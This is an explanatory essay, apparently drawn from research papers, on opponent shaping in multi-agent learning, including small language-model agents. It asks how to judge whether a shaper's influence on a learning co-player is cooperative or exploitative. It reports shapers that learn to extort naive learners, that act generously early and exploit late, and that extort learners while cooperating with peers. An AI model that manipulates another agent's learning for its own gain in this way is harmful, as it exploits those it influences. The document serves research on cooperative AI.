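# Judging whether influence on a learning co-player is cooperative or exploitative: baselines and welfare criteria

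## What shaping a learner means, and why the verdict needs a comparison

Opponent shaping is the practice, in multi-agent machine learning, of choosing an agent's behaviour for its effect on what another agent learns. The idea goes back to *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017). They used "opponent" for convenience, but the method also applies where both sides can gain, so "co-player" is a better word for the agent whose learning is the target. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) presents shaping as a way to reach outcomes that benefit everyone, but notes that it can also be used to exploit the learner. It can be hard to tell which has happened in a particular case, because the same pair of payoffs can fit either description.

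### The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the naive learner

Most research on shaping uses small games, especially the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025). Each cell lists the shaper's payoff first and the co-player's second.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
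|---|---|---|
| **Shaper cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Shaper defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers are easier to remember if each player starts the round with 1, and cooperating means giving up that 1 so that the other player receives 3. Two cooperators end with 1 − 1 + 3 = 3 each. A defector who meets a cooperator keeps the 1 and receives 3, for a total of 4, while the cooperator ends with 0. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, call this special case the donation game. Not every prisoner's dilemma has this form. In the version Lee and colleagues use, defecting on a cooperator earns 5, and the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does.

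In a single round of the donation game, a player gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's one-shot Nash equilibrium, meaning that each action is a best reply to the other.

Repetition changes the incentives because a player can now react to earlier moves. A rule for doing so is called a policy. The best-known policy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

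A naive learner is an agent that improves its own payoff by trial and error and treats the other agent's policy as a fixed part of the environment. After each match, it adjusts its own policy slightly in whichever direction would have raised its payoff against the policy it just faced. It can discover that its partner punishes defection, because a fixed policy can still respond to the learner's moves. But it doesn't account for the possibility that the partner's way of punishing may change, perhaps because of what the learner does.

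Suppose a naive learner's partner cooperates with probability *p* after the learner has cooperated and with probability *q* after it has defected. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises its chance of receiving 3 in the next round by *p* − *q*. Over a long match, the learner therefore gains by cooperating when 3(*p* − *q*) is more than 1, that is, when the gap between *p* and *q* exceeds one third. At exactly one third, the learner gets the same payoff whatever it does, which is the condition Hilbe and colleagues give for what they call an equalizer strategy. A naive learner moves toward cooperation against tit-for-tat, where the gap is 1, and toward defection against a partner who always defects, where the gap is 0.

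Two naive learners usually end up in mutual defection. If *p* and *q* are uniform random numbers, *p* − *q* exceeds one third only two times in nine, so most starting partners make defection the better choice. As each learner cooperates less in every situation, its *p* and *q* both fall toward zero, the gap between them shrinks, and the other learner has even less reason to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that randomly initialised learners of this kind defect with high probability, and Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same with a pair of small language models.

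### How a shaper works

A shaper is an agent that takes into account how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Some papers use the term "learning-aware agent". *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into two families.

In the first family of methods, the shaper predicts the co-player's next update. A naive learner tries to raise its payoff against the co-player's present policy. The agent of Foerster and colleagues instead tries to raise its payoff against the policy the co-player will have after one more naive learning step. It maximises $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, where $V^1$ is the shaper's expected payoff, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the parameters of the shaper's and co-player's policies, and $\Delta\theta^2$ is the co-player's expected step. The co-player steps in the direction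 that improves its own payoff. That direction depends on $\theta^1$, so the shaper can steer the step by changing its own policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, it does this by making cooperation more rewarding for the co-player, and two agents that both do this arrive at tit-for-tat. The method is limited because the shaper needs to know or estimate the co-player's policy, payoffs and learning rule, and because it looks only one step ahead.

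The second family of methods uses a longer horizon instead of predicting how the co-player will learn. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) treat the co-player's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next match. The shaper can learn this game by ordinary trial and error, without a model of how the co-player learns. Garcia Segura and colleagues use trials of five matches, each twenty rounds long. The co-player updates after every match, using only that match, while the shaper keeps a running count of past outcomes across all five and updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total payoff over the hundred rounds. A shaper that cooperates with a defector for a while gets 1 less per round than it would from mutual defection. No naive learner would accept that loss, but the shaper's total includes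 the later matches, in which a co-player that has learned to cooperate makes up for it.

A shaper may have to keep changing its own behaviour to get this effect. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, a shaper brought a naive learner to cooperate in about 93 per cent of rounds. When the same shaper played its final policy from the first match onward, the learner cooperated in only 14 per cent. In other cases the shaper can keep one policy throughout while the learner adapts to it. The standard example is extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while taking the larger share of the gain over mutual defection.

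In either case, the judge has to assess a shaping episode, one stretch of interaction in which a shaper influences a co-player. It is recorded as a payoff for each player. Papers in this field often use "episode" to mean a single match, but a shaping episode normally spans many matches.

### Three other games

The prisoner's dilemma mixes conflict with common interest. Some questions about shaping arise only when that mixture is different, as it is in three other games. Their payoffs also come from Garcia Segura and colleagues.

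In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The payoffs always sum to zero, so whatever a shaper gains, its co-player loses.

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 2 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and get −5 each. The game has two stable outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. These payoffs total 4 unless the drivers crash, so a shaper that teaches its co-player to swerve may change who gets what without changing the total.

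Stag Hunt is mainly a problem of coordination. If both hunters go for the stag, they get 4 each. If only one does, that hunter gets 0 and the one who goes for the hare gets 3. If both go for the hare, they get 1 each. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and the first is better for everyone, but naive learners can settle on the second. A shaper that moves its co-player to the stag does not gain at the co-player's expense, so few would object to calling its influence cooperative.

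### One outcome, two descriptions

Suppose that a shaper in the prisoner's dilemma has taught its co-player to cooperate in every round, and that the payoffs per round have settled at 3.4 for the shaper and 1.8 for the co-player. An extortioner produces these payoffs if it cooperates six times in ten after the co-player cooperates and always defects after the co-player defects.

The case for calling the shaper's influence cooperative is strong. Both players do better than the 1 each they would have got from mutual defection. Cooperating with this shaper is also in the co-player's own interest, as Lu and colleagues point out about extortion generally. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) observe more broadly, in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, that adding a learning-aware agent to a group of naive ones often improves the results for all of them, even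 though the learning-aware agent is purely self-interested.

The case for calling it exploitative is about as good. The co-player cooperates every time and gets 1.8, when mutual cooperation would have given it 3. The shaper gets more than it would from mutual cooperation by defecting in four rounds out of ten on a partner who never defects. Weis and colleagues describe a learner in this position as pushed into "unfair cooperation". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* notes that extortion can pass as fundamentally prosocial because it induces cooperation, but that the cooperation is inequitable because one player's payoff dominates in an otherwise symmetric game.

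Everyone in this dispute has the payoffs right. The disagreement comes partly from the word "cooperate", which names both a move in the game and a kind of relationship. The co-player makes the cooperative move every time, whether the relationship is cooperative or exploitative. The rule that anyone who defects on a cooperator is exploiting them refers only to the shaper's conduct, but it relies on an unstated comparison, since the defection is objectionable because the co-player would otherwise have received 3. The rule also fails to carry over to some other games. Matching Pennies has no cooperative move, and in Chicken, going straight against a driver who swerves is one of the two pure-strategy equilibria.

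A shaper's motive doesn't settle the verdict either. The agents of Foerster and colleagues, who reciprocate with one another, and the extortioners of Lu and colleagues all pursue their own payoff. The goal does affect what a shaper will do. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the method of Lu and colleagues led every co-player tested to full cooperation once the shaper's goal was the average payoff of both players. But a selfish goal can lead to an equal split or a very unequal one, so it doesn't settle how to judge the 3.4 and 1.8.

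### Baseline and criterion

The two descriptions differ because each depends on two choices that people seldom state when they use it. One is the baseline, the payoffs with which the shaped outcome is compared. The other is the welfare criterion, the rule for deciding which changes from the baseline count as good.

Pareto improvement is a common criterion, and whether an outcome meets it can depend on the baseline. A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Compared with mutual defection, the shaper gains 2.4 and the co-player gains 0.8, so the outcome qualifies. Compared with mutual cooperation, the shaper gains 0.4 but the co-player loses 1.2, so it does not.

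With mutual defection still the baseline, the verdict also depends on the welfare criterion. Total welfare, the sum of the payoffs, has risen from 2 to 5.2, so a utilitarian approves. Someone who cares about how the players divide the gain may not, because the shaper took 2.4 of the extra 3.2, or three quarters. Total welfare also counts against the shaper if the baseline is again mutual cooperation, which yields 6. The missing 0.8 was lost in the rounds when the shaper kept its 1 instead of turning it into 3 for its partner.

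The choice of baseline needs defending as much as the choice of criterion does. The shaper's advocate can object that mutual cooperation was never a possible outcome, since two naive learners would have ended up with 1 each. The critic can reply that tit-for-tat would also have taught the co-player to cooperate and would have given both players 3, but the shaper passed it over for an extra 0.4 a round. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether the fair comparison is with what would have happened without the shaper or with what the shaper could have done instead, and the payoff table doesn't settle that.

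Judging a shaping episode therefore takes a series of steps, and the order matters:

1. Record the payoffs, which means deciding which rounds count, because a co-player may do badly while it is learning and well afterwards, or the reverse.
2. Build the baselines. The main candidates are what two naive learners would have got, the one-shot Nash payoff, the security payoff (the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does) and the best payoff the co-player could have achieved. In the prisoner's dilemma the first three all come to 1, which hides the differences between them; in Chicken and Stag Hunt they can separate.
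3. Apply each criterion to each baseline: whether the co-player at least got its security payoff, whether the change is a Pareto improvement, what happened to total welfare, and who received the gain.
4. Find the combinations that disagree.
5. Decide which comparison should govern the use of the word "exploitative", and give a reason that does not depend on the verdict it produces.

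## Recording who got what in a shaping episode

Before comparing a shaped outcome with a baseline, a judge has to record what the shaper and the co-player got. This means choosing the period over which to measure payoffs, the payoff function to use, and the agents to include. Two judges who agree on the baseline and the welfare criterion can still reach opposite verdicts if they make these choices differently.

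### One method, four pairs of payoffs

The experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues are a good running example because they use one method in several games and are described in enough detail to check the payoffs. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. Each model reads a description of the game and the previous round's moves, then answers with a single letter. Both learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a choice more likely when it earned more than expected and keeps each update small.

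Garcia Segura and colleagues ran each shaping experiment five times with different random seeds. Each trial consisted of five twenty-round matches. After training, each pair played another 100 matches. The table shows the average payoffs per round from those 100 matches, with the shaper's payoff listed first in the last column.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
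| Matching Pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In Chicken, too, the shaper got almost exactly the outcome it preferred. The shaper's prompt includes a count of past outcomes and a naive learner's does not, so the extra information might explain these results. To test this, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current match. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learners still ended with 1.00.

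The players' average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma determine how often each one cooperated. A player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives the other player 3, so if the shaper cooperates in a fraction *s* of rounds and the co-player in a fraction *k*, the shaper gets 1 − *s* + 3*k* and the co-player gets 1 − *k* + 3*s*. Payoffs of 3.96 for the shaper and 0.10 for the co-player therefore mean that the co-player cooperated in more than 99 per cent of rounds and the shaper in about 3 per cent.

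In the Stag Hunt, two naive learners both settled on the hare in 90 per cent of runs, for a payoff of 1 each, and both settled on the stag in the other 10 per cent, for a payoff of 4 each. The average is 1.30, but no pair settled at that value. The shaper nearly quadrupled each player's payoff compared with the typical run, but added nothing compared with the runs that settled on the stag. An average can serve as a summary, but the judge should also keep the payoffs from each run.

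The wording of the prompt also affects the payoffs. When Garcia Segura and colleagues showed the models the prisoner's dilemma payoffs as a table instead of a sentence, the shaper got 3.50 and the co-player 0.53. The shaper still got more than the co-player, but the co-player's payoff was five times as high as with the sentence.

### The period

Suppose a co-player gets 3 a round for its first 40 learning updates, while the shaper cooperates with it. The shaper then starts defecting, and the co-player keeps cooperating and gets 0 a round for the next 60 updates. The co-player's average payoff is (40 × 3 + 60 × 0) / 100 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 it would have got in a naive pair, but its final payoff of 0 is less.

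The shaper in this example gets 3 and then 4, for an average of 3.6. If we compare average payoffs, both players gained from the shaping, but if we compare final payoffs, the shaper gained and the co-player lost everything it would otherwise have had.

The average also depends on where the record stops. With one round per update, the co-player has collected 120 points by update 40 and collects nothing afterwards, so its average falls below 1 once the record runs past update 120. Someone could therefore make the shaper look better or worse by choosing when to stop the record.

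The opposite pattern causes the same problem. A co-player that gets 0 for 70 updates and 3 for the next 30 averages only 0.9, but it ends with the full payoff from mutual cooperation. If the arrangement lasts, later payoffs make up for the early losses, but a record that stops at update 100 leaves those payoffs out.

The right measure depends on whether anyone receives the payoffs during learning. If two agents train in a simulator before their owners put them to work, the training payoffs are only signals for adjusting the models, so the final payoff is what matters. If the co-player learns while trading or negotiating for somebody, early payoffs are as real as late ones, so the total over the whole period matters. Garcia Segura and colleagues have this second situation in mind when they warn about language models that keep learning from their interactions with other agents.

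Their tables, however, report only the matches played after training, not the co-player's payoffs during it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating often, then cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally let it decline slowly. A co-player that always cooperates earns an average payoff of three times the shaper's cooperation rate, so it does better than the naive pair's 1 only while the shaper cooperates in more than a third of rounds. Whether the co-player did better than the naive pair over the whole of training depends on how long the shaper stayed above that rate, which the final 0.10 doesn't show.

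Two co-players can also end with nearly the same payoff after being treated differently during the episode. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained shapers against learners that started out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. The learners' final payoffs were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 respectively. But the shapers withdrew their cooperation more quickly from the learners that started out cooperative, and had to treat the learners that mostly defected well for longer before they could exploit them. The least cooperative learner probably did noticeably better than the others along the way, which the nearly identical final payoffs don't show.

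The co-player's 0.10 may also not be permanent, because cooperation was not its best reply to the final shaper. The shaper cooperated in about 3 per cent of rounds, so a co-player that always defected would have got at least 1 a round. A naive learner that kept learning would therefore have a reason to return to defection, although it might take a long time to discover this because it was defecting only about once in 400 rounds. Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same exploitation when they tested the trained pairs in matches of 50 and 100 rounds, with the co-player getting 0.09. Those tests show that the trained policies are stable in longer matches, but not whether the co-player would have recovered with more training.

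Meulemans and colleagues tracked payoffs and behaviour throughout the learning period. Their shaper plays a naive learner for 20 matches of 10 rounds and tries to maximise its total payoff over all of them. Defection is rare in the early matches, but toward the end the shaper exploits the cooperation it has built up. Defecting in an early match teaches the learner to defect, which lowers the shaper's later payoffs, whereas in the last match there are no later payoffs to lose. The shaper would therefore look generous to someone who recorded only the early matches and exploitative to someone who recorded only the last.

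An average over the whole period can make shaping look good for the co-player even when the shaper clearly gets the better deal. Meulemans and colleagues also tested their method in CleanUp-lite, a small game in which two players collect apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Either player can spend time cleaning the river, and either can "zap" the other, which freezes it for five steps. The shapers taught naive learners to zap less and to do more of the cleaning than the shapers did. Even so, the naive learners collected more apples on average than they did against agents trained by other methods.

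This result supports a favourable verdict, with two reservations. First, the comparison is with other kinds of trained partner, and the naive learner might have done better or worse with a second naive learner than with those. Second, the payoff counts only apples. Cleaning takes time that a player could have spent collecting, so the extra work appears in the record only as fewer apples. A judge who thinks an unequal division of labour matters for its own sake would have to record it separately.

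The safest practice is to keep the whole series of payoffs and report both the average and the final value. If only one figure can be reported, the judge should choose the period it covers before looking at the results. The natural choice is the period over which the shaper was maximising its own payoff, because that includes both the payoff it gave up to teach the co-player and the payoff it gained as a result.

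### The payoff function

The strangest pair of payoffs in the table is 5.88 and 2.86, because no outcome in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma gives either player more than 4. The payoffs used in training, listed in the paper's appendix, explain the pair. Garcia Segura and colleagues wanted to see whether shaping could also produce cooperation, so they raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the other payoffs unchanged, including the co-player's 3 for mutual cooperation.

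To restate the result in the original payoffs, the judge has to subtract the bonus of 3 from every round in which both players cooperated. The paper doesn't list how many such rounds there were after training, but the two payoffs are so close to their maximum that the share must be about 95 per cent. The bonus therefore accounts for about 2.85 of the shaper's 5.88, which leaves about 3.03. The shaper comes out slightly ahead because in most of the remaining rounds it defected while the co-player cooperated.

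In the original payoffs, the shaper got about 3.03 and the co-player 2.86, so the shaper took about 52 per cent of the gain over mutual defection. Counting the bonus raises that share to 72 per cent, which makes the episode look far less fair than it was. The naive pair's payoffs need no correction, because both learners always defected and so never earned the bonus.

The shaper was trained to maximise the quantity that came to 5.88, but this figure includes a bonus that was only a number in the training procedure and made nobody better off. Garcia Segura and colleagues suggest that the bonus could represent an intrinsic reward, something like satisfaction at reaching the best joint outcome. If the shaper really had such a satisfaction, it would belong in the shaper's welfare. If somebody paid a real bonus, the record would also have to include the payer. When a company pays its sales staff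 3 for each completed deal, the staff are richer by 3 and the company is poorer by 3.

The same mistake can make an unequal outcome look equal. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered encouraging cooperation by rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. They report that this moved the equilibrium to an outcome in which the shaper cooperates and the co-player defects. This happens because, with the summed reward, the shaper always gets 2 more in a single round by cooperating than by defecting. The co-player's payoffs are unchanged, so it still gains 1 by defecting.

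When the shaper cooperates and the co-player defects, the original payoffs are 0 for the shaper and 4 for the co-player. The shaper's reward is the sum of the two payoffs, so both players receive a reward of 4. The rewards make the split look equal, even though the shaper's original payoff was 0. Adding the rewards also overstates total welfare as 8 instead of 4, because it counts the co-player's payoff twice.

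Training rewards also differ from payoffs in smaller ways. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a language model received a reward of −1 during training when its answer wasn't a legal move. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave these rounds out of their results, which is reasonable, since such answers occurred in about 2 per cent of cases. Even if the judge blamed the co-player for all of them and applied the penalty to it, its payoff would fall only from 0.10 to about 0.08.

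The judge should therefore calculate both players' payoffs using the game's original rewards, and should make an exception only when it can identify who receives the extra amount. This also keeps the shaped outcome comparable with the naive pair's outcome, since that pair usually played for the original payoffs.

### Who belongs to the episode

So far the record has included only the shaper and the co-player. Some experiments give a reason to include other agents too, because exploiting one learner can prepare the shaper to cooperate with a different agent.

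Meulemans and colleagues show how this happens in the prisoner's dilemma. A shaper that trains only against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting. When two of these extortioners train against each other, both become cooperative. An extortioner's policy rewards its partner for cooperating, so each gains by cooperating more. Neither can wait for the other to give in as a naive learner would, because the other doesn't adapt from one match to the next.

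Meulemans and colleagues trained a group of shapers that met naive learners in three quarters of their encounters and other shapers in the rest. These shapers learned to cooperate with one another, but shapers trained only with other shapers kept defecting because they never saw anyone respond to their influence. The shapers in the mixed group weren't told whom they were facing. They worked it out from how the other agent played, then cooperated with other shapers and kept extorting the naive learners.

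Weis and colleagues found a similar sequence with a different kind of learner. Their co-player learns in context, meaning that it adapts within a single match by reacting to the history of play, without changing its parameters. This leaves it open to the same influence as a naive learner. Weis and colleagues first trained such an agent against a wide range of fixed opponents and then froze its parameters. A new agent trained against the frozen one learned to extort it. When they paired two of these extortioners, both moved toward cooperation. But with a simpler training algorithm, some pairs cooperated for a while and then fell back into mutual defection.

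Suppose a shaper extorted a learner in an earlier episode and cooperation followed later. Can a judge assessing the earlier episode count the later cooperation in the shaper's favour?

A good argument for doing so is that the later cooperation would not have happened without the earlier extortion, at least in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, where shapers that trained only with each other never learned to cooperate. Anyone deciding whether to use this kind of training should consider its main benefit.

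But the gains went to different agents from the ones that lost. Meulemans and colleagues reset the naive learners to their starting parameters after each course of training, and the learner that Weis and colleagues froze takes no part in the later matches between extortioners. None of these learners receives any of the gain, and a payoff to someone else can't change what they got. If it could, no treatment of a co-player would count as exploitation as long as it produced a large enough benefit elsewhere.

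A judge who counts later gains must also count later losses. The shapers of Meulemans and colleagues cooperate with one another, but they meet naive learners three times as often as they meet each other, and extort them every time. A record that included later gains and losses might not favour the shapers. The result would depend on how many naive learners there were and how much each one lost. That is a question about the whole training method, so it needs a separate record.

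The verdict on a single episode should therefore rest on the payoffs of the shaper and the co-player in it. If the same co-player gains later, the judge can include that gain by extending the period. This applies to the main experiment of Weis and colleagues, in which the agents play half of their matches against each other and half against fixed opponents. Each agent is both a learner that others can extort and a shaper that tries to extort them. The same agents that lose out early in training cooperate later, so their early losses and later gains belong in one record.

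Recording who got what is harder when one agent starts as a copy of another. In the mixed group that played CleanUp-lite, Meulemans and colleagues started each naive learner as a copy of one of the shapers, because a learner that started from scratch would have learned too slowly. The two copies have separate payoffs from the moment they start playing, so the shaper's later gains don't make up for the naive learner's earlier losses, even though both started as the same agent. The naive learner does the cleaning, and its parameters are gone by the time the shapers share the apples.

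## Comparing with two naive learners

Most shaping papers compare the shaped outcome with the naive-pair baseline, the payoffs the two agents get when both are naive learners. Garcia Segura and colleagues use it to establish what to expect without shaping. The judge has to make several choices to build the baseline, and some of them can reverse the verdict.

### Building the baseline

To build this baseline, the judge replaces the shaper with a naive learner and runs the training again. Everything about the co-player must stay the same, including its game, payoffs, starting policy, information, learning rule, learning rate, and number of updates. The replacement pursues the same payoff as the shaper did.

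One rerun is not enough, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose the judge makes *K* pairs of runs. In pair *k* the co-player starts from the policy $\theta_k$ twice, once facing the shaper and once facing the naive stand-in. The effect of the shaping on the co-player is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[u(\text{shaper},\theta_k) - u(\text{naive},\theta_k)\right]$$

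Here *u* is the co-player's payoff over the period the judge chose. If Δ is positive, the co-player gained from the shaping. The same calculation with the other agent's payoff gives the shaper's gain. The experiments described below average the shaped runs and the naive runs separately, which also estimates Δ but doesn't show which co-players gained and which lost.

The main argument for this baseline is that it isolates the effect of shaping. A co-player may do badly because the game is harsh, because it learns slowly, or because it started from a poor policy. These causes are present in both runs, so subtracting one result from the other cancels them. The comparison also requires only a second run of the same experiment, not a theory of what the co-player deserved.

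The subtraction works only if the stand-in resembles the shaper in everything except the shaping. In practice, a shaper often has more information than a naive learner and far more training before the episode starts, so a careful experiment needs extra controls.

### Replacing the shaper or removing it

Replacing the shaper with a naive learner can give a very different baseline from removing the shaper and leaving the co-player alone. In the Coin Game, a common test in this field, a red player and a blue player move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two naive learners grab every coin they can reach and get about 0 each, because the losses cancel the gains. A player alone on the grid would get 1 for every coin and lose nothing.

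Suppose a shaped co-player ends up with 0 in this game. It has done no worse than it would have with a naive partner, though it has lost all the coins it could have collected alone. Any ordinary learner in the shaper's place would have caused the same loss, so we can't attribute it to shaping.

Removal is the right comparison for deciding whether the co-player should enter the game at all, while replacement is the right one for judging the influence on its learning. The two happen to give the same payoff in the donation game, since a player keeps its 1 both when it has no partner and when both players defect.

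### How researchers have built it

Foerster and colleagues compared pairs of their shapers with pairs of naive learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and the lone cooperator gets −3. Over 50 training runs, two shapers averaged −1.06 per round and two naive learners averaged −1.98.

This comparison replaces both agents at once, so it can't measure a shaper's effect on a naive learner. In another experiment, one shaper played one naive learner. The shaper got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, against −1.99 each for two naive learners playing each other, so the naive learner gained 0.45 a round. Estimating this gain from the comparison between matching pairs would give 0.92, about twice as much.

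In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) train a shaper until its payoff settles, then freeze its parameters and pair it with a new naive learner. They compare this pairing with two controls. In the trained-together control, two naive learners start from scratch and learn together. In the experienced-partner control, they freeze one learner from a fully trained naive pair and let a new naive learner adapt to it.

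The experienced-partner control is needed because the shaper has already played the game many times when it meets a beginner, and an experienced agent can hurt a beginner without steering its learning. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that a practised agent could pick up every coin before the newcomer reached it, leaving the newcomer no rewards to learn from. If a shaper got its results this way, a practised naive learner would get them too. After Khan and colleagues centred each player's view of the grid on itself, newcomers learned to collect about as many coins as their experienced opponents.

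The two controls together separate the effect of a partner's experience from the effect of its shaping. In the Coin Game, a naive learner scored 0.26 a match beside another beginner, −0.30 beside an experienced naive learner, and −3.35 beside the shaper that Khan and colleagues designed. The partner's experience therefore explains about 0.6 of the loss, and the shaping about 3.0. When the co-players kept learning for longer, the newcomer facing an experienced naive learner almost caught up, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.31 for a learner in a pair that had trained together. The newcomer facing the shaper fell further behind, to −4.84, so more practice did not remove the effect of the shaping.

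One drawback of using the experienced partner as a baseline is that it no longer learns. In Chicken, a naive learner from a trained pair has already settled on swerving or going straight, so the newcomer's best payoff is fixed before its first move. The trained-together pair is a better guide to how two learners would have divided the outcomes, though the experienced partner is better for checking the shaper's head start.

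### Does a shaper usually leave everyone better off?

The naive-pair baseline lets us test the observation by Meulemans and colleagues that adding a learning-aware agent to naive learners "often leads to better learning outcomes for all agents involved". They cite three earlier papers for this, by Khan and colleagues, by Lu and colleagues (on model-free shaping), and by Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (*The Good Shepherd*, 2022).

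Khan and colleagues ran the methods of all three papers on the same games. Their shaper is a single network whose memory lasts through all its matches with one co-player. Lu and colleagues' method divides the work between two networks, while Balaguer and colleagues' method uses one network with no memory of earlier matches. The table gives only the co-player's payoff, per round in the plain prisoner's dilemma and per match in the other games. It leaves out Matching Pennies, in which a shaper can gain only at its co-player's expense. For the two grid games, it uses the stronger of two versions of the two-network method.

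| Game | Two naive learners | One network with memory | Two networks | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| Coin Game | 0.26 | −3.35 | 2.27 | −4.17 |
| Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 5.56 | 21.49 | 23.88 | 24.35 |

In all nine cases the shaper did better than it would have in a naive pair. The co-player did better in five cases and worse in four, so "often" is fair, but the claim would be wrong almost half the time if taken as a rule. Three of the five gains come from a single game, and in the plain prisoner's dilemma two of the three methods left the co-player with less than it would have got from mutual defection. The paper by Lu and colleagues also contains a counterexample.

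In the game that produced three gains, a player can limit which tokens the other collects, and this helps explain the gains. The players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens on a grid, and when they meet, each plays the prisoner's dilemma with the mixture it has collected. The single-network shaper picked up nearly all the tokens, especially the defect ones, during the first 20 matches, so the co-player had mostly cooperate tokens left. The co-player got some reward from meeting the shaper with these tokens, so it learned to prefer them. Eventually about 60 per cent of its tokens were cooperative, compared with about 10 per cent for naive learners. The shaper taught the co-player by narrowing its choices, and the co-player ended with almost four times the naive pair's payoff.

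The experiments in *The Good Shepherd* are harder to use as evidence because Balaguer and colleagues plotted only the shaper's own payoff. They tested the shaper in 12 two-player games and compared its payoff with those of other shaping strategies, such as tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma it did clearly better than all of them, but its payoff alone doesn't show whether it taught the co-player to cooperate sooner or took more from a co-player that was already cooperating. The −1.3 in the table fills part of this gap, since it is the co-player's payoff when Khan and colleagues ran the same method.

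Balaguer and colleagues also studied a game in which the shaper has no interests of its own. Four participants each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent, and the shaper divides it among them. The researchers trained the shaper to maximise the participants' average payoff, and they earned more on average than under four standard rules for dividing the pool, such as equal shares. This held with simulated learners and with 236 groups of people, although the researchers had to discard 39 per cent of the responses because participants had dropped out.

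A higher average doesn't mean that everyone gained. In the experiment with people, the four participants started with 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If they keep their money, the average is 0.55. If they all contribute everything and the pool is split equally, each gets 0.88, which raises the average but leaves the richest participant 0.12 worse off. Supporting a claim about "all agents involved" would require each participant's payoff. This game also has no natural naive-pair baseline, because the shaper is an institution, not a rival player. The sensible comparisons are with another institution or with none.

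### When naive pairs settle on different outcomes

In Chicken, naive pairs can reach either of two stable outcomes, and averaging the two gives payoffs that match neither. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained ten naive pairs in this game because they saw that each pair settled on one driver going straight, for a payoff of 3, and the other swerving, for a payoff of 1. Each player averaged 2.00 across the runs, so each must have gone straight in half of them. With a shaper, the co-player got 1.01 and the shaper 2.98.

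The co-player lost about 1 a round compared with the average, nothing compared with the runs in which it would have been the one to swerve anyway, and about 2 compared with the runs in which it would have gone straight.

With two naive learners, the co-player had an even chance of getting 3 or 1. The shaper made 1 nearly certain, which reduced the co-player's expected payoff by about 1. That is the right estimate of the average loss before an episode starts, when nobody knows which way a naive pair would have gone. Someone assessing a particular co-player afterwards may want to know whether it would have got 3. The matched runs described earlier can give some evidence, provided the stand-in's starting policy is a fair substitute for the shaper's.

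The even chance is also uncertain because it comes from only ten runs. Five out of ten gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 81 per cent for the true share, so the co-player's expected payoff in a naive pair could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.6. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points would take about a hundred runs.

The starting policies can also completely determine the result, as they did in Garcia Segura and colleagues' extra-information control in Chicken. Of the two naive learners, the one that saw a count of past outcomes got 2.60 and the other got 1.38. This made it look as though extra information alone could have the same effect as shaping.

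But the better-informed learner started with an advantage. At the beginning of training, it went straight while the other learner swerved in 40 per cent of rounds. The researchers then changed the labels for the other learner's moves from S and G to N and M. Such labels affect a language model's initial behaviour, and this time the other learner went straight while the better-informed one swerved in 46 per cent of early rounds. Every run ended with 1.00 for the better-informed learner and 3.00 for its partner.

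When a shaper faced a co-player with the new letters, the co-player got 1.01, the same payoff as before. Here that is a loss of about 2 a round, because this co-player won every time in the control. The stand-in in that control had the extra count, so it wasn't quite an ordinary naive learner. Still, a judge who used the average of 2 as the baseline for every co-player in Chicken would have underestimated this one's loss by half.

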